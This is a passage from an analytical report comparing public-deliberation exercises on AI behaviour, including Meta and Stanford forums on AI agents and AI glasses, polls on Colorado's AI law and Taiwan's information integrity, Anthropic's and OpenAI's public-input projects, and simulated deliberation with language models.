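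The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that participants "indicated an openness" to risky uses "in deliberation" if there were safeguards, and Meta writes that people were "more open" to autonomy with safeguards. Both statements compare agents that have safeguards with agents that don't, rather than opinions before and after the weekend, so they don't show that deliberation made people more open to risky uses.

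The most useful change in 2025 was the move from transparency to approval. If an agent is about to pay the wrong person, requiring approval gives the user a chance to stop the payment, while transparency alone might only reveal the mistake afterward. Approval matters most when an action is hard to reverse.

Approval works less well when users cannot judge what they are approving. Most people can tell whether $340 is too much for electricity, but far fewer can tell whether an agent has chosen the right dose of a blood-pressure drug. Pressing "confirm" would add little protection if the patient just trusted the agent's calculation. The summaries describe final approval as a safeguard for both medical and financial tasks, but a medical agent would probably need a doctor's approval as well as the patient's.

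Repetitive tasks can also be risky. Paying the rent is among the most repetitive household tasks, and a mistake could lead to someone losing their home. Little harm follows if an agent makes a mistake with a one-off task like booking a table for an anniversary. A rule that let agents do any routine task would therefore allow some of the payments people have most reason to worry about.

### Asking about culture instead of guessing

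Participants in both forums preferred agents that adapt to a user's region or culture over standardised ones. Support for this rose in Saudi Arabia in 2024, and Hernandez Marquez reports significant support in Turkey. The Industry-Wide Forum also considered how agents should learn about cultural norms. Americans and Indians preferred agents to ask the user directly instead of inferring the norms from location or language data.

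This preference is sensible because the inferences can easily be wrong. An agent that plans a family's holidays might conclude from a user's Hindi that they celebrate Diwali, though many Hindi speakers are Muslim or Christian. Asking the user avoids this mistake, and the agent doesn't need to analyse their location to make the inference. But it adds another interruption to the clarifying questions and approval requests that participants also wanted.

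An agent can ask less often if it stores the user's answers and lets the user correct them. But people's norms vary with the situation. Someone may want formal language for letters to their in-laws and informal language for everyone else, or observe a fast in some years and not in others. An agent that asked once and applied the answer to everything would still be guessing, though from better information.

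Asking the user also doesn't help when the norm affects somebody else. A landlord could sincerely tell an agent that local custom is to let flats only to families of a certain religion. In 2023, participants were more willing to accept national perspectives from chatbots when a human rights condition was attached. The summaries of the agent forums include no such condition, so they give a designer no reason to think that participants wanted an agent to follow every custom its user describes.

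Language limited who could express a view on this. CDDRL reports that participants in 2024 deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so the Nigerians and South Africans presumably used English. People who speak only Hausa or Zulu could hardly have taken part, though they have more to gain from a culturally adapted agent than fluent English speakers in Lagos or Johannesburg.

Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online deliberation can also exclude people with little technological skill or no quiet place at home. Meta says participants receive help with devices, internet access and childcare where they need it, which should reduce the problem. Such help cannot do much for people who are uneasy with technology, and they may be the ones who most need an agent to explain its actions before taking them.

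### An agent that pays a bill

Suppose a company wants to build an agent that pays household bills, and wants to follow the forums' findings as closely as possible. Participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive tasks but were cautious about financial ones, and paying bills is both. The safer reading of the findings is that the agent may collect the bills, check them and prepare the payments, but needs the user's approval before making any payment.

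The other findings add some details to the design. The user chooses whether the agent remembers account numbers and past amounts, and can delete them later. If the user has two bank accounts, the agent asks which to use. If the agent writes to the electricity company to dispute a charge, the employee who reads the message should probably know that an agent sent it, although it's unclear from the summaries whether participants had people other than the user in mind. If the user looks after an elderly parent, the agent asks whether to pay the parent's bills too, instead of inferring family duties from the user's country.

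The remaining question is how often the agent should ask for approval. For example, an agent might handle six payments in one month. Four are correct: $1,200 for rent, $60 for water, $40 for a phone and $15 for a streaming service. The fifth is an electricity bill for $340 instead of the usual $90, because the company misread the meter. The sixth is a fake invoice for $45 from a firm the user has never paid.

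| When the agent asks for approval | Requests that month | Electricity bill of $340 | Fake invoice of $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every payment | 6 | User can stop it | User can stop it |
| Before any payment above $100 | 2 | User can stop it | Agent pays it |
| Before the first payment to anyone new | 1 | Agent pays it | User can stop it |
| Before a payment to anyone new, or one more than 20% above the usual amount | 2 | User can stop it | User can stop it |

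Only the first rule gives the user final approval of each payment. It is also the most likely to fail through habit, since someone who has confirmed thirty correct bills in a row may confirm the next without reading it. Fraudsters can avoid a $100 limit by sending small invoices, though such a limit seems natural for a task whose risk depends on money. The last rule does best here, but I chose errors that it can detect. It also lets $1,200 leave the account without the user being asked, and a user with a balance of only $900 would have wanted to be asked first.

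The company could let each user pick a rule, which would fit the participants' wish for control. It would still have to choose a default and decide whether a standing instruction, such as "always pay the water bill", counts as final approval. Some participants who supported the safeguard may have pictured a standing instruction, and others a button to press every time.

The summaries also don't mention who bears the loss when an approved payment turns out to be wrong. Approval gives users a chance to object, but it can also protect the company, which may argue that the user accepted the $340 bill by confirming it. People who favoured final approval as a safeguard might have supported it less if it also made them liable for the agent's mistakes.

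A future forum could settle some of this with more specific proposals. Participants could rate whether an agent may pay a familiar bill of up to $20, $100 or $500 without asking, with amounts adjusted for each country. They could also weigh fewer interruptions against a lower risk of error, on the kind of two-sided scale the organisers used in 2023 to ask about help with relationships. Designers could use the answers, though they would become outdated as prices and agents change.

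### The 2026 Industry-Wide Forum

Siu announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, which was to cover a wider range of questions about agents. The lab's announcement does not name the companies joining. It is not clear whether the forum has taken place, and neither the lab nor Meta appears to have released any findings from it.

Meta's list of forums, updated on 5 June 2026, has no entry for 2026. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, an announcement of a symposium planned for 27 July 2026, lists only the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum. The first forum was held in autumn, and both pages date from before autumn 2026, so a forum could still have been held later that year.

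A seminar notice on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Information Technology* page probably gives the wrong year for the 2025 forum. It advertises Siu discussing a "recently completed" 2026 forum, but it links to the announcement of the 2025 results and names the same six companies.

The July symposium was an invitation-only meeting of industry leaders and experts with no sample of the public, so it was not a substitute for a forum. It covered trust in AI, public knowledge of it and the "obstacles people face in adopting AI", and the lab promised guidelines for building safe and useful agents. This focus on public knowledge and adoption does not quite fit the 2025 findings. Participants who would not let an agent handle their medical care without safeguards were judging what agents should do, and better public education would not necessarily change that judgment.

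## Who should set the rules: forums on AI glasses and on AI law

Unlike a chatbot's settings, which mostly affect the user, a decision to record with AI glasses affects everyone nearby, who may not know they are near a camera. In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum in the United States and India where participants rated when the glasses should record. They also rated whether users, companies, governments, workplaces and schools, the AI assistant in the glasses, or nobody should decide how people use them.

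The results came out in June 2026. The announced sample was 550 people (300 plus 250), but the two country reports cover 580. Gelauff and colleagues count 600 in the discussion rooms. They say reports usually include only people who completed both surveys, which could explain the drop from 600 to 580. The announced 550 may have been a recruitment target.

### When the glasses should record

Participants rated three arrangements. The table gives the percentage in favour of each, from the tables in the lab's reports.

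| Proposal | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone when to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 39.4% |
| The glasses work out what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
| The user controls processing, and the glasses capture only when told to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81.0% | 81.2% |

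User control was the most popular arrangement in both countries. American support for letting the glasses decide alone fell by only two points, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, because most of those who had been neutral or undecided apparently came down against it. In India, opposition rose from 30.1% to 51.8%. (The text of the Indian report puts support after deliberation at 29.4%, which is a slip. Only the table's 39.4% adds up to 100% with the other answers.)

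Among Indian participants, 39.4% favoured glasses that capture without the user's involvement and 81.2% favoured glasses that capture only on command, so at least a fifth must have favoured both, although the two conflict. They may have been inclined to agree with whatever the survey proposed. They may also have had different situations in mind, since the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants accepted automatic recording in emergencies and automatic processing to help people with disabilities. In that case, a company could meet their preferences by leaving the user in control and offering an emergency mode.

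The discussions do little to explain why the countries differed, because it is unclear which country some of the quoted speakers came from. The American and Indian reports print several of the same quotations, including one about glasses that could "turn itself on in an emergency situation", although the Americans deliberated in English and the Indians in Hindi.

Participants objected to constant recording because it could intrude on people who don't want to be filmed, and because the wearer's own data could leak. Giving the wearer control helps much more with leaks than with intrusion, since the wearer's choice to film does nothing for a passenger filmed on a bus. None of the three arrangements gave bystanders a say, so a company should not take the high support for user control as public agreement that the wearer's consent is enough.

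The organisers also asked participants to imagine that AI glasses were common ten years from now. Support for user control was almost the same as for the present, at 82.6% in the United States and 79.2% in India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that people value control whether or not most others wear the glasses. Participants may also have repeated their earlier answers, since they had rated the same three statements about the present in the same survey. It is also hard to predict at a weekend event how it would feel to live among people who all wear cameras.

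Indians expected far more benefit from the glasses than Americans did. After deliberation, 84.8% of Indians thought the glasses would help with the tasks their jobs require, compared with 35.8% of Americans. For daily needs, the figures were 74.2% and 39.1%. Indians were also more likely to think the glasses would be valuable for developing skills, both in office jobs (85.0% versus 54.5%) and in hands-on jobs such as construction (80.5% versus 50.0%). People who expect a device to help them may tolerate more automation from it. However, the Indian sample included many young, urban graduates, so these figures probably overstate enthusiasm among Indians.

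The published results leave out part of the survey. Participants rated their willingness to share data for AI research in return for some benefit, a question presumably of great interest to Meta. But the American report gives figures only where urban, suburban and rural participants differed. After deliberation, sharing financial data in return for help with investments or taxes received an average rating of 3.13 from rural participants, 4.47 from urban participants and 4.64 from suburban participants.

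The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that participants preferred wearables tailored to their culture and broadly supported "AI agents capable of responding to emotional cues", but neither country report includes a proposal on either subject. Both findings closely match the results of the 2024 forum on agents, so the lab may have carried them over by mistake.

### Who should decide

The next table gives support after deliberation for each possible decision-maker. "Private" means places such as the home, where individuals set the rules.

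| Who should decide | US, public places | US, work and school | US, private | India, public places | India, work and school | India, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves, based on social norms | 67.9% | 49.4% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| Workplaces and schools | – | 80.4% | – | – | 79.6% | – |
| Companies | 23.9% | 34.1% | 15.2% | 53.3% | 55.5% | 42.4% |
| Governments | 38.9% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 74.1% | 70.5% | 47.3% |
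| The AI assistant | 19.6% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 24.3% | 17.4% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 36.8% | 47.1% |

The countries differed most over government rules for public places, which 74.1% of Indians and 38.9% of Americans supported. Part of this 35-point gap probably comes from the Indian participants' readiness to agree, since four of the five proposals for public places had the support of at least half of them. A rough correction is to compare support for government rules with each country's average across the five proposals. Support was 17 points above the average in India and 4 points above it in the United States, so the countries still seem to differ, but by about 13 points rather than 35.

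It is also unclear whether Indians preferred government rules to individual choice. Individual choice was ahead before deliberation, by 73.3% to 64.9%, and government rules were ahead afterwards, by 74.1% to 71.4%. A lead of under three points among 261 people could easily be due to chance. The Indian report calls both options "the most supported proposal" within a few sentences of each other. Meta describes "a slight preference" for governments, which is about the strongest claim the data support.

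Participants in the countries agreed on letting workplaces and schools decide. American support rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and opposition fell from 20.6% to 8.5%. Americans' average rating of this proposal changed more than their rating of any other proposal about the glasses, though the report does not compare this change with the one in the control group.

Participants mostly gave reasons for restricting the glasses, such as the risk that students would cheat or that workplaces would lose control of private data. But an employer who may decide how people use AI glasses could also require warehouse staff to wear them all day, and the proposal didn't distinguish between banning the glasses and requiring them. Some of the 80% might have answered differently if the question had been about compulsory recording. Government rules may also matter most to employees in such cases, and 36.0% of Americans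 and 70.5% of Indians wanted governments to decide at work and school too.

Another difficulty is that the word "companies" is ambiguous. For public places, it most naturally means the firms that make the glasses, but for work it could also mean the employer. American support for letting companies decide was ten points higher for work and school than for public places, and it rose by 11 points during the forum. Some of those supporters may have been thinking of their employer rather than a manufacturer such as Meta.

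The AI assistant was an odd candidate to set the rules, because the company that builds it also decides what it will allow. Before deliberation, 62.4% of Indian participants would have let the assistant decide in public places, and 57.6% would have let companies decide. Afterwards, support fell to 50.0% for the assistant and 53.3% for companies. Perhaps participants had realized that letting the assistant decide largely means letting its maker decide. They did like some specific uses, such as an assistant that checks a map to see whether the wearer is in a government building where recording is forbidden, though there it would be enforcing a rule that somebody else had made.

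### How people can want both control and rules

In the United States, 67.9% of participants wanted people to decide for themselves in public places and 64.5% opposed having no rules there, so at least 32% held both views. In India, at least 45% wanted both individuals and governments to decide.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The proposal on individual choice included the words "based on social norms and expectations", so its supporters accepted some limits on that choice. Different parties can also decide different things. A government could ban secret recording and require a visible light whenever the camera is on, and a gym could ban the glasses from its changing rooms. Within those limits, the wearer would still choose whether to film a street musician.

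Participants seem to have reasoned this way about private places. Only 15.2% of Americans wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses at home. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in the discussions, many participants wanted companies and governments to set basic privacy protections, especially on consent to recording. They also accepted that someone in a shared home should get the others' consent. They apparently took "deciding how people can use AI glasses" to mean detailed control, and saw a consent rule as milder.

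Separate ratings cannot show who participants think should prevail when the parties disagree. Suppose a city bans AI glasses from playgrounds and a father wants to use them to film his daughter there. A participant who supported both individual choice and government rules could side with either. Future forums could describe a few such conflicts and ask participants to choose. Their answers would be more useful to a legislature than another finding that people support both.

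### A poll on Colorado's AI law

Meta could follow the forum's advice on recording by changing its product, but lawmakers have to decide which duties to impose on everyone. Stanford's lab has also used Deliberative Polls for that purpose. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals in the Colorado AI Act. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), that 2024 state law was the first in the United States to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a landlord that uses one to screen tenants.

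The poll concerned algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. Participants discussed the use of AI in housing, in medical care and at work. They also considered what rights consumers should have and what the law should require of developers and deployers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the act let people correct wrong personal data behind a decision and appeal for human review where technically feasible. One rule in the act did apply to chatbots, requiring anyone who deployed an AI system meant to interact with consumers to tell them it was AI.

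The national sample had 202 participants and a control group of 273. A separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. The lab's page on the poll lists these figures and the topics but leaves the ratings to a final report. The Colorado sample is very small for judging state opinion. Even if organisers had drawn the 52 people at random, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so 60% support for a proposal would not show that most Coloradans backed it. Comparing the participants with the controls would also miss most effects smaller than about one point on the 0 to 10 scale.

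The date and size of the national poll are uncertain. Gelauff and colleagues list an American deliberation on AI policies in September 2025 with 186 people in its rooms. Their counts are usually higher than the published ones, but this one is lower.

By the time of the poll, Colorado was already rewriting the law. Technology companies had objected that it would stifle innovation and cost too much, and in August 2025 legislators postponed enforcement until June 2026, according to StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework*. In October, the month of the poll, Governor Jared Polis assembled a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts. The group met in private and reached unanimous agreement in March 2026, according to Clark Hill's *CO Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial CO AI Act* (2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The state never implemented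 the original act, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

The replacement is narrower. It drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination laws instead, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Deployers no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or carry out a lengthy impact assessment.

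The amended law keeps several consumer rights. If an automated system materially influences a decision to refuse someone a flat, the landlord has to explain the system's role in plain language. The applicant can have a wrong income figure corrected, but can't use this right to challenge the risk score itself, because Zweifel-Keegan points out that it doesn't cover predictions and scores. EPIC, an American privacy group, adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that people can obtain human review in some cases but cannot sue over violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) reports that companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

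The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it. The state was still drafting the rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least twelve months after the rules are final before they must comply. The same rulemaking covers a separate Colorado law on chatbots.

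The poll was therefore about a law that never took effect. Participants' views on correcting data and getting a human review would still be useful, because the new law keeps versions of both rights. Their views on what deployers owe the public are harder to apply, since legislators have removed some of the main duties. A poll in early 2025, before the special session, would have been more likely to inform the rewrite.

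### Taiwan's poll on AI and information

Taiwan's government commissioned its own poll, which made it easier for the results to reach officials. Participants discussed how to use AI against false information, deepfakes and forged media, and whether large platforms should regulate themselves or face more government oversight. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that 447 citizens took part on 23 March 2024.

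Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says recruitment used random text messages sent from the government's official short code. This is closer to random sampling than an opt-in panel is, but people still had to answer a message from the government, and the event was not limited to ordinary citizens. According to a transcript on SayIt, an online archive of Taiwanese officials' conversations, 120 of the more than 450 participants were practitioners. If the published results include these practitioners without reducing their weight, about a quarter of the opinions come from people with professional knowledge of the subject.

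The discussions were also short. Gelauff and colleagues list two hours of scheduled room time, and their figures imply that people spent about an hour and a quarter there on average.

Support for holding platforms responsible for AI was very high, though it fell slightly. The ministry's results are quoted in *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a personal note in Japanese on Scrapbox. After deliberation, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, down 3.2 points, and 85.5% supported substantial fines on platforms that harm it through mistaken or abusive use of AI, down 4.4 points. The high level of support matters much more than the falls, which the note's title emphasizes. At least 70% of participants must have agreed with both statements, so they evidently did not see platform responsibility as an alternative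 to government penalties.

Both statements were easy to agree with. The one about fines covered platforms that had already done harm through their own error or abuse, and it did not specify the size of the fine or who would decide what counts as harm. A government that wants to regulate speech on platforms would need answers to those questions, especially the second, before claiming public backing.

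Afterwards, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, presented the participants' consensus to representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. Participedia reports that officials also hoped the opinions of citizens and digital practitioners would help them set fuller standards for evaluating AI, and that the ministry had recently established a centre for that purpose. Taiwan's cabinet was drafting a general AI law at the time, and the ministry hoped its public consultations would inform policymakers, according to its *Alignment Assemblies*.

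This poll had a more direct route to policy than the Colorado poll, but a meeting with companies and a hope of informing legislation do not show that it changed any rule. Support for fines was already about 90% before deliberation, so the ministry could have learned from an ordinary survey that the public wanted them.

Other governments may get similar help. In December 2025, 226 people in Brazil discussed how public legal aid services should buy and govern AI. Gelauff and colleagues list this deliberation but found no published report on it.

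### Trust in companies and the state

The questions were about who should have authority, so the answers do not show that Indians trust their government or that Americans trust only themselves. One Indian participant said the government had the "strongest authority" over public affairs, a remark more about its power than its honesty. Participants in India also worried that the government, like companies, could use footage from the glasses to watch people without permission.

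The lab reports that Americans doubted government's motives, competence and ability to enforce any rule. They still preferred it to companies as the authority over public places, by 38.9% to 23.9%, and for the home they rejected both equally. A company therefore could not reasonably treat their distrust of government as support for writing the rules itself.

The Taiwanese figures do not show trust in platforms either. "Responsibility" can mean being in charge or taking the blame, and someone who distrusts a platform might well want it to take the blame. Most participants who wanted platforms to bear responsibility also wanted fines, so many of them probably meant blame.

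The sponsors' interests may also have affected which questions participants were asked. Meta sells AI glasses, and a preference for user control suits it fairly well, since some participants reasoned that people who misuse their glasses should be held responsible. None of the published proposals addressed whether the manufacturer should share that responsibility. Taiwan's ministry regulates the digital industry, and its poll included fines for platforms. Asking participants in a Meta forum about similar fines for makers of AI glasses would be a good way to find out whether people who want control over a device also want its maker to pay when something goes wrong.

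## How the findings compare with other ways of asking the public

A Deliberative Poll takes a weekend of each participant's time, which limits how often anyone can hold one. Three other exercises demanded less of participants, and each asked roughly a thousand people how AI should behave. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic had Americans write and vote on rules for a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI had people in 19 countries rank possible chatbot answers. The same year, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people in about 60 countries about AI agents in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations.

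| | Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Global Dialogues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,545 | 1,002 | About 1,000 | 1,037 |
| Task | Rate fixed proposals, discuss them, rate them again | Vote on short statements and add new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Answer questions in writing and rate other people's answers |
| Contact with other participants | Live video discussion | Voting on their statements | None | Reading and rating their answers |
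| People likely to be missing | Those unwilling to give up a weekend | Those unfamiliar with generative AI | Those who don't read English | Rural people |
| Result | Ratings, with changes compared with a control group | A list of principles and a model trained on them | Proposed edits to OpenAI's rules | Percentages and widely shared statements |

### Permission, human backup and blame

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which participants recruited through the online panel Prolific type their answers on a platform called Remesh. According to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), people in a Remesh dialogue first learn about the issue, then answer open questions and rate some of one another's answers. Software estimates whether each person would agree with the answers they didn't see, so the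 agreement figures for open answers are partly predictions.

In the Global Dialogues round on agents, around eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if asking made the systems slower. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum also wanted to approve risky actions, but its organisers published no percentages. Unlike most forum proposals, the Global Dialogues question included a drawback, though "slower" could mean a two-second pause or a payment that waits until the user wakes up.

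The two results are not independent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the sixth round as a joint effort with the Industry-Wide Forum, and the project also helped vet the forum's briefing materials. The agreement between the results is therefore weaker confirmation than if two teams had worked separately.

The options offered may also have affected people's answers. In the forum on AI glasses, far more Americans supported glasses that capture only on command than glasses that decide what to capture and then ask permission. Some of the eight in ten who chose an agent that asks before paying might likewise have preferred one that never proposes a payment.

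The Collective Intelligence Project found that 94% of people who use AI daily at work want a person to step in when it makes an error. That figure excludes everyone who uses AI less. Three quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important, and most held the builders primarily accountable, ahead of users and regulators. These answers help answer who should pay when an agent gets a bill wrong, a question the published summaries of the agent forums leave open. They also resemble the results of the Taiwanese poll, in which most participants wanted large platforms to be mainly responsible for the integrity of information.

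### Breadth against precision

When a reader asked about the method, the Collective Intelligence Project called its participants a "stratified representative sample". Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, is more cautious, although he works for the project. He describes the sampling as purposive, meaning that the organisers selected people to get a certain mix instead of drawing them at random, and he measures how closely that mix matches the world's population:

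GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the sample in group i and qᵢ is that group's share of the population. A perfect match scores 1. The Indian sample for the forum on glasses, for example, was 61.8% male in a population that is about 51.5% male. The shares of men and women are each off by 10.3 points, and half the sum of those gaps is 10.3 points, so the sample would score about 0.90 for gender. The sixth Global Dialogues round scored 0.995.

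That round scored much lower when Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together. It got 0.34, which means about two thirds of the sample would have to belong to different groups for it to match the world. A sample of a thousand people can't match 2,699 groups perfectly, but the best possible allocation would have scored about 0.79.

Weighting can correct some of this but makes the estimates less precise. Hadfield calculates that, once weighted for those three traits, the 1,037 participants give about as much information as a random sample of 202. The margin of error on "eight in ten" would then be roughly 5.5 points instead of 2.4, which still leaves a large majority. The shortage of rural people is more damaging, because weighting by country and by urban or rural residence leaves the equivalent of a random sample of only about 96 people per round, on average.

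The Global Dialogues sample covers about 60 countries, with an average of 17 participants in each, so it provides some evidence about opinion across many countries but almost none about any particular one. The 2023 chatbot forum had over 300 participants in each of its four countries, so it is the better source on whether Germans and Brazilians disagree.

Figures from the same series can also differ for unclear reasons. The project reported in its post on the sixth round that 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and described this result as steady across rounds. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, gives 58% for "local elected representatives". The word "local" might explain part of the gap, or one figure may be wrong. The 20-point gap is larger than the rise in support for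 any proposal during the 2023 forum.

### Letting the public write the rules

Participants in Anthropic's exercise could add their own proposals, which participants in a Deliberative Poll cannot do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the exercise on Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

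The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) After the organisers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or unusable, 275 remained. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to do so. An agent with access to email could, so the same suggestion would now deserve a vote.

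The organisers chose among the remaining statements with a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One with 100% and 50% scores only 0.5, even though most participants support it. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own list, which had 95.

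The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their list of principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were.

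The model trained on the public's principles gave answers slightly less like Americans' political opinions, liberal or conservative, probably because it declined to take sides more often. People evidently don't want a chatbot to repeat their views back to them, so a company cannot learn how people want a model to behave just by measuring their political opinions.

As far as Huang and colleagues know, the exercise produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles supplied by the public. Participants had no briefing with arguments on both sides and did not talk with each other. The organisers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data. A Deliberative Poll can include them because participants spend part of the weekend learning about the subject.

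*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) presents Anthropic's exercise alongside the forums, which Siu runs with Fishkin, as an example of the industry adopting "more deliberative forms of public input". This overstates how deliberative Anthropic's method is, because voting on statements written by strangers exposes people to other opinions but doesn't require anyone to answer an objection.

### Ranking answers instead of policies

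OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and gave their reasons, but weren't asked to judge abstract rules or read the Model Spec. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time.

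If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing answers two at a time, as its reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests, random ranking would have scored 50%. The 80% figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking read a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might rank the answers differently.

Ranking answers has an advantage over rating proposals. People asked whether chatbots may say offensive things have to imagine examples, which may be very different, whereas OpenAI's participants could all read the same answer. The disadvantage is that somebody then has to turn thousands of rankings into a general rule. OpenAI had both a researcher and an AI system propose changes to the Model Spec, but it did not show the final proposals to participants. In effect, its staff did the deliberating when they weighed the proposals against safety policy and the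 risk of mass manipulation, which participants had not been asked to consider. OpenAI adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others.

### Where the answers agree

The findings from different methods are most alike on facts and honesty. In the 2023 forum, between 65% and 84% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to cite only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets. Anthropic's participants produced principles that favoured objectivity and opposed giving information without high confidence in it. OpenAI found that participants largely shared its principles on objectivity and expressing uncertainty. These three exercises used different samples and tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than the agreement between Global Dialogues and the Industry-Wide Forum.

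Findings on disclosure are harder to compare. Forum participants wanted to know when a chatbot remembers conversations or imitates a human, and people in Global Dialogues wanted agents to explain their reasoning. The main results from Anthropic and OpenAI are about whether answers are honest, rather than about disclosure. A chatbot can answer a question about train times truthfully without telling the user that it is storing their travel plans.

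The methods give different impressions of how much people disagree. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. But many of the statements were uncontroversial, like "AI should be respectful", and selecting by group-aware consensus then removed most of the divisive ones. Participants in the 2023 forum split when asked directly about offensive jokes and romance with chatbots. The views of OpenAI's participants differed most from its Model Spec on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. A company that looks only for common ground could easily miss serious disagreements like these.

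Deliberation only partly explains why the forums' results differ from those of other methods. Before the 2023 discussions began, between 67% and 78% of participants in each country already favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if the user knew. An ordinary poll would have found the same majority. The discussions changed opinions more on less familiar questions, such as whether AI glasses should determine automatically when to record. Far more American participants opposed this afterwards.

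Siu argues that deliberation leaves people "better equipped to weigh competing tradeoffs". That may well be true, but the Global Dialogues question about slower agents tested a trade-off better than most forum proposals did, though Global Dialogues participants had much less time to think.

Researchers could separate the effects of sample and deliberation with little extra work. The Collective Intelligence Project invites other organisations to submit questions for Global Dialogues, so Stanford's lab could submit one from its next forum, word for word. If answers from the same country differed between Global Dialogues and the forum's first survey, the reason would probably be the samples or the setting, because forum participants take that survey before they deliberate.

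### Simulated participants

The cheapest substitute would use language models instead of people. A company could give the models the profiles of a representative sample, have them debate, and count their votes within hours. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this against South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6.

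The researchers built 498 simulated participants from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey, giving each a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated the process with six language models. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

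| Stage | Real panel | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% | 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. The panel's first survey, at 57.0%, predicted the final result far better than any simulation, so in this case an ordinary opinion poll would have been a better low-cost substitute for the panel.

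A simulation can also come close to the real panel's result by accident. The model that started at 89.0% fell to 61.4% after reading the summaries, only two points from the panel's figure. But the panel had become slightly more favourable at that stage, while the model had become much less favourable.

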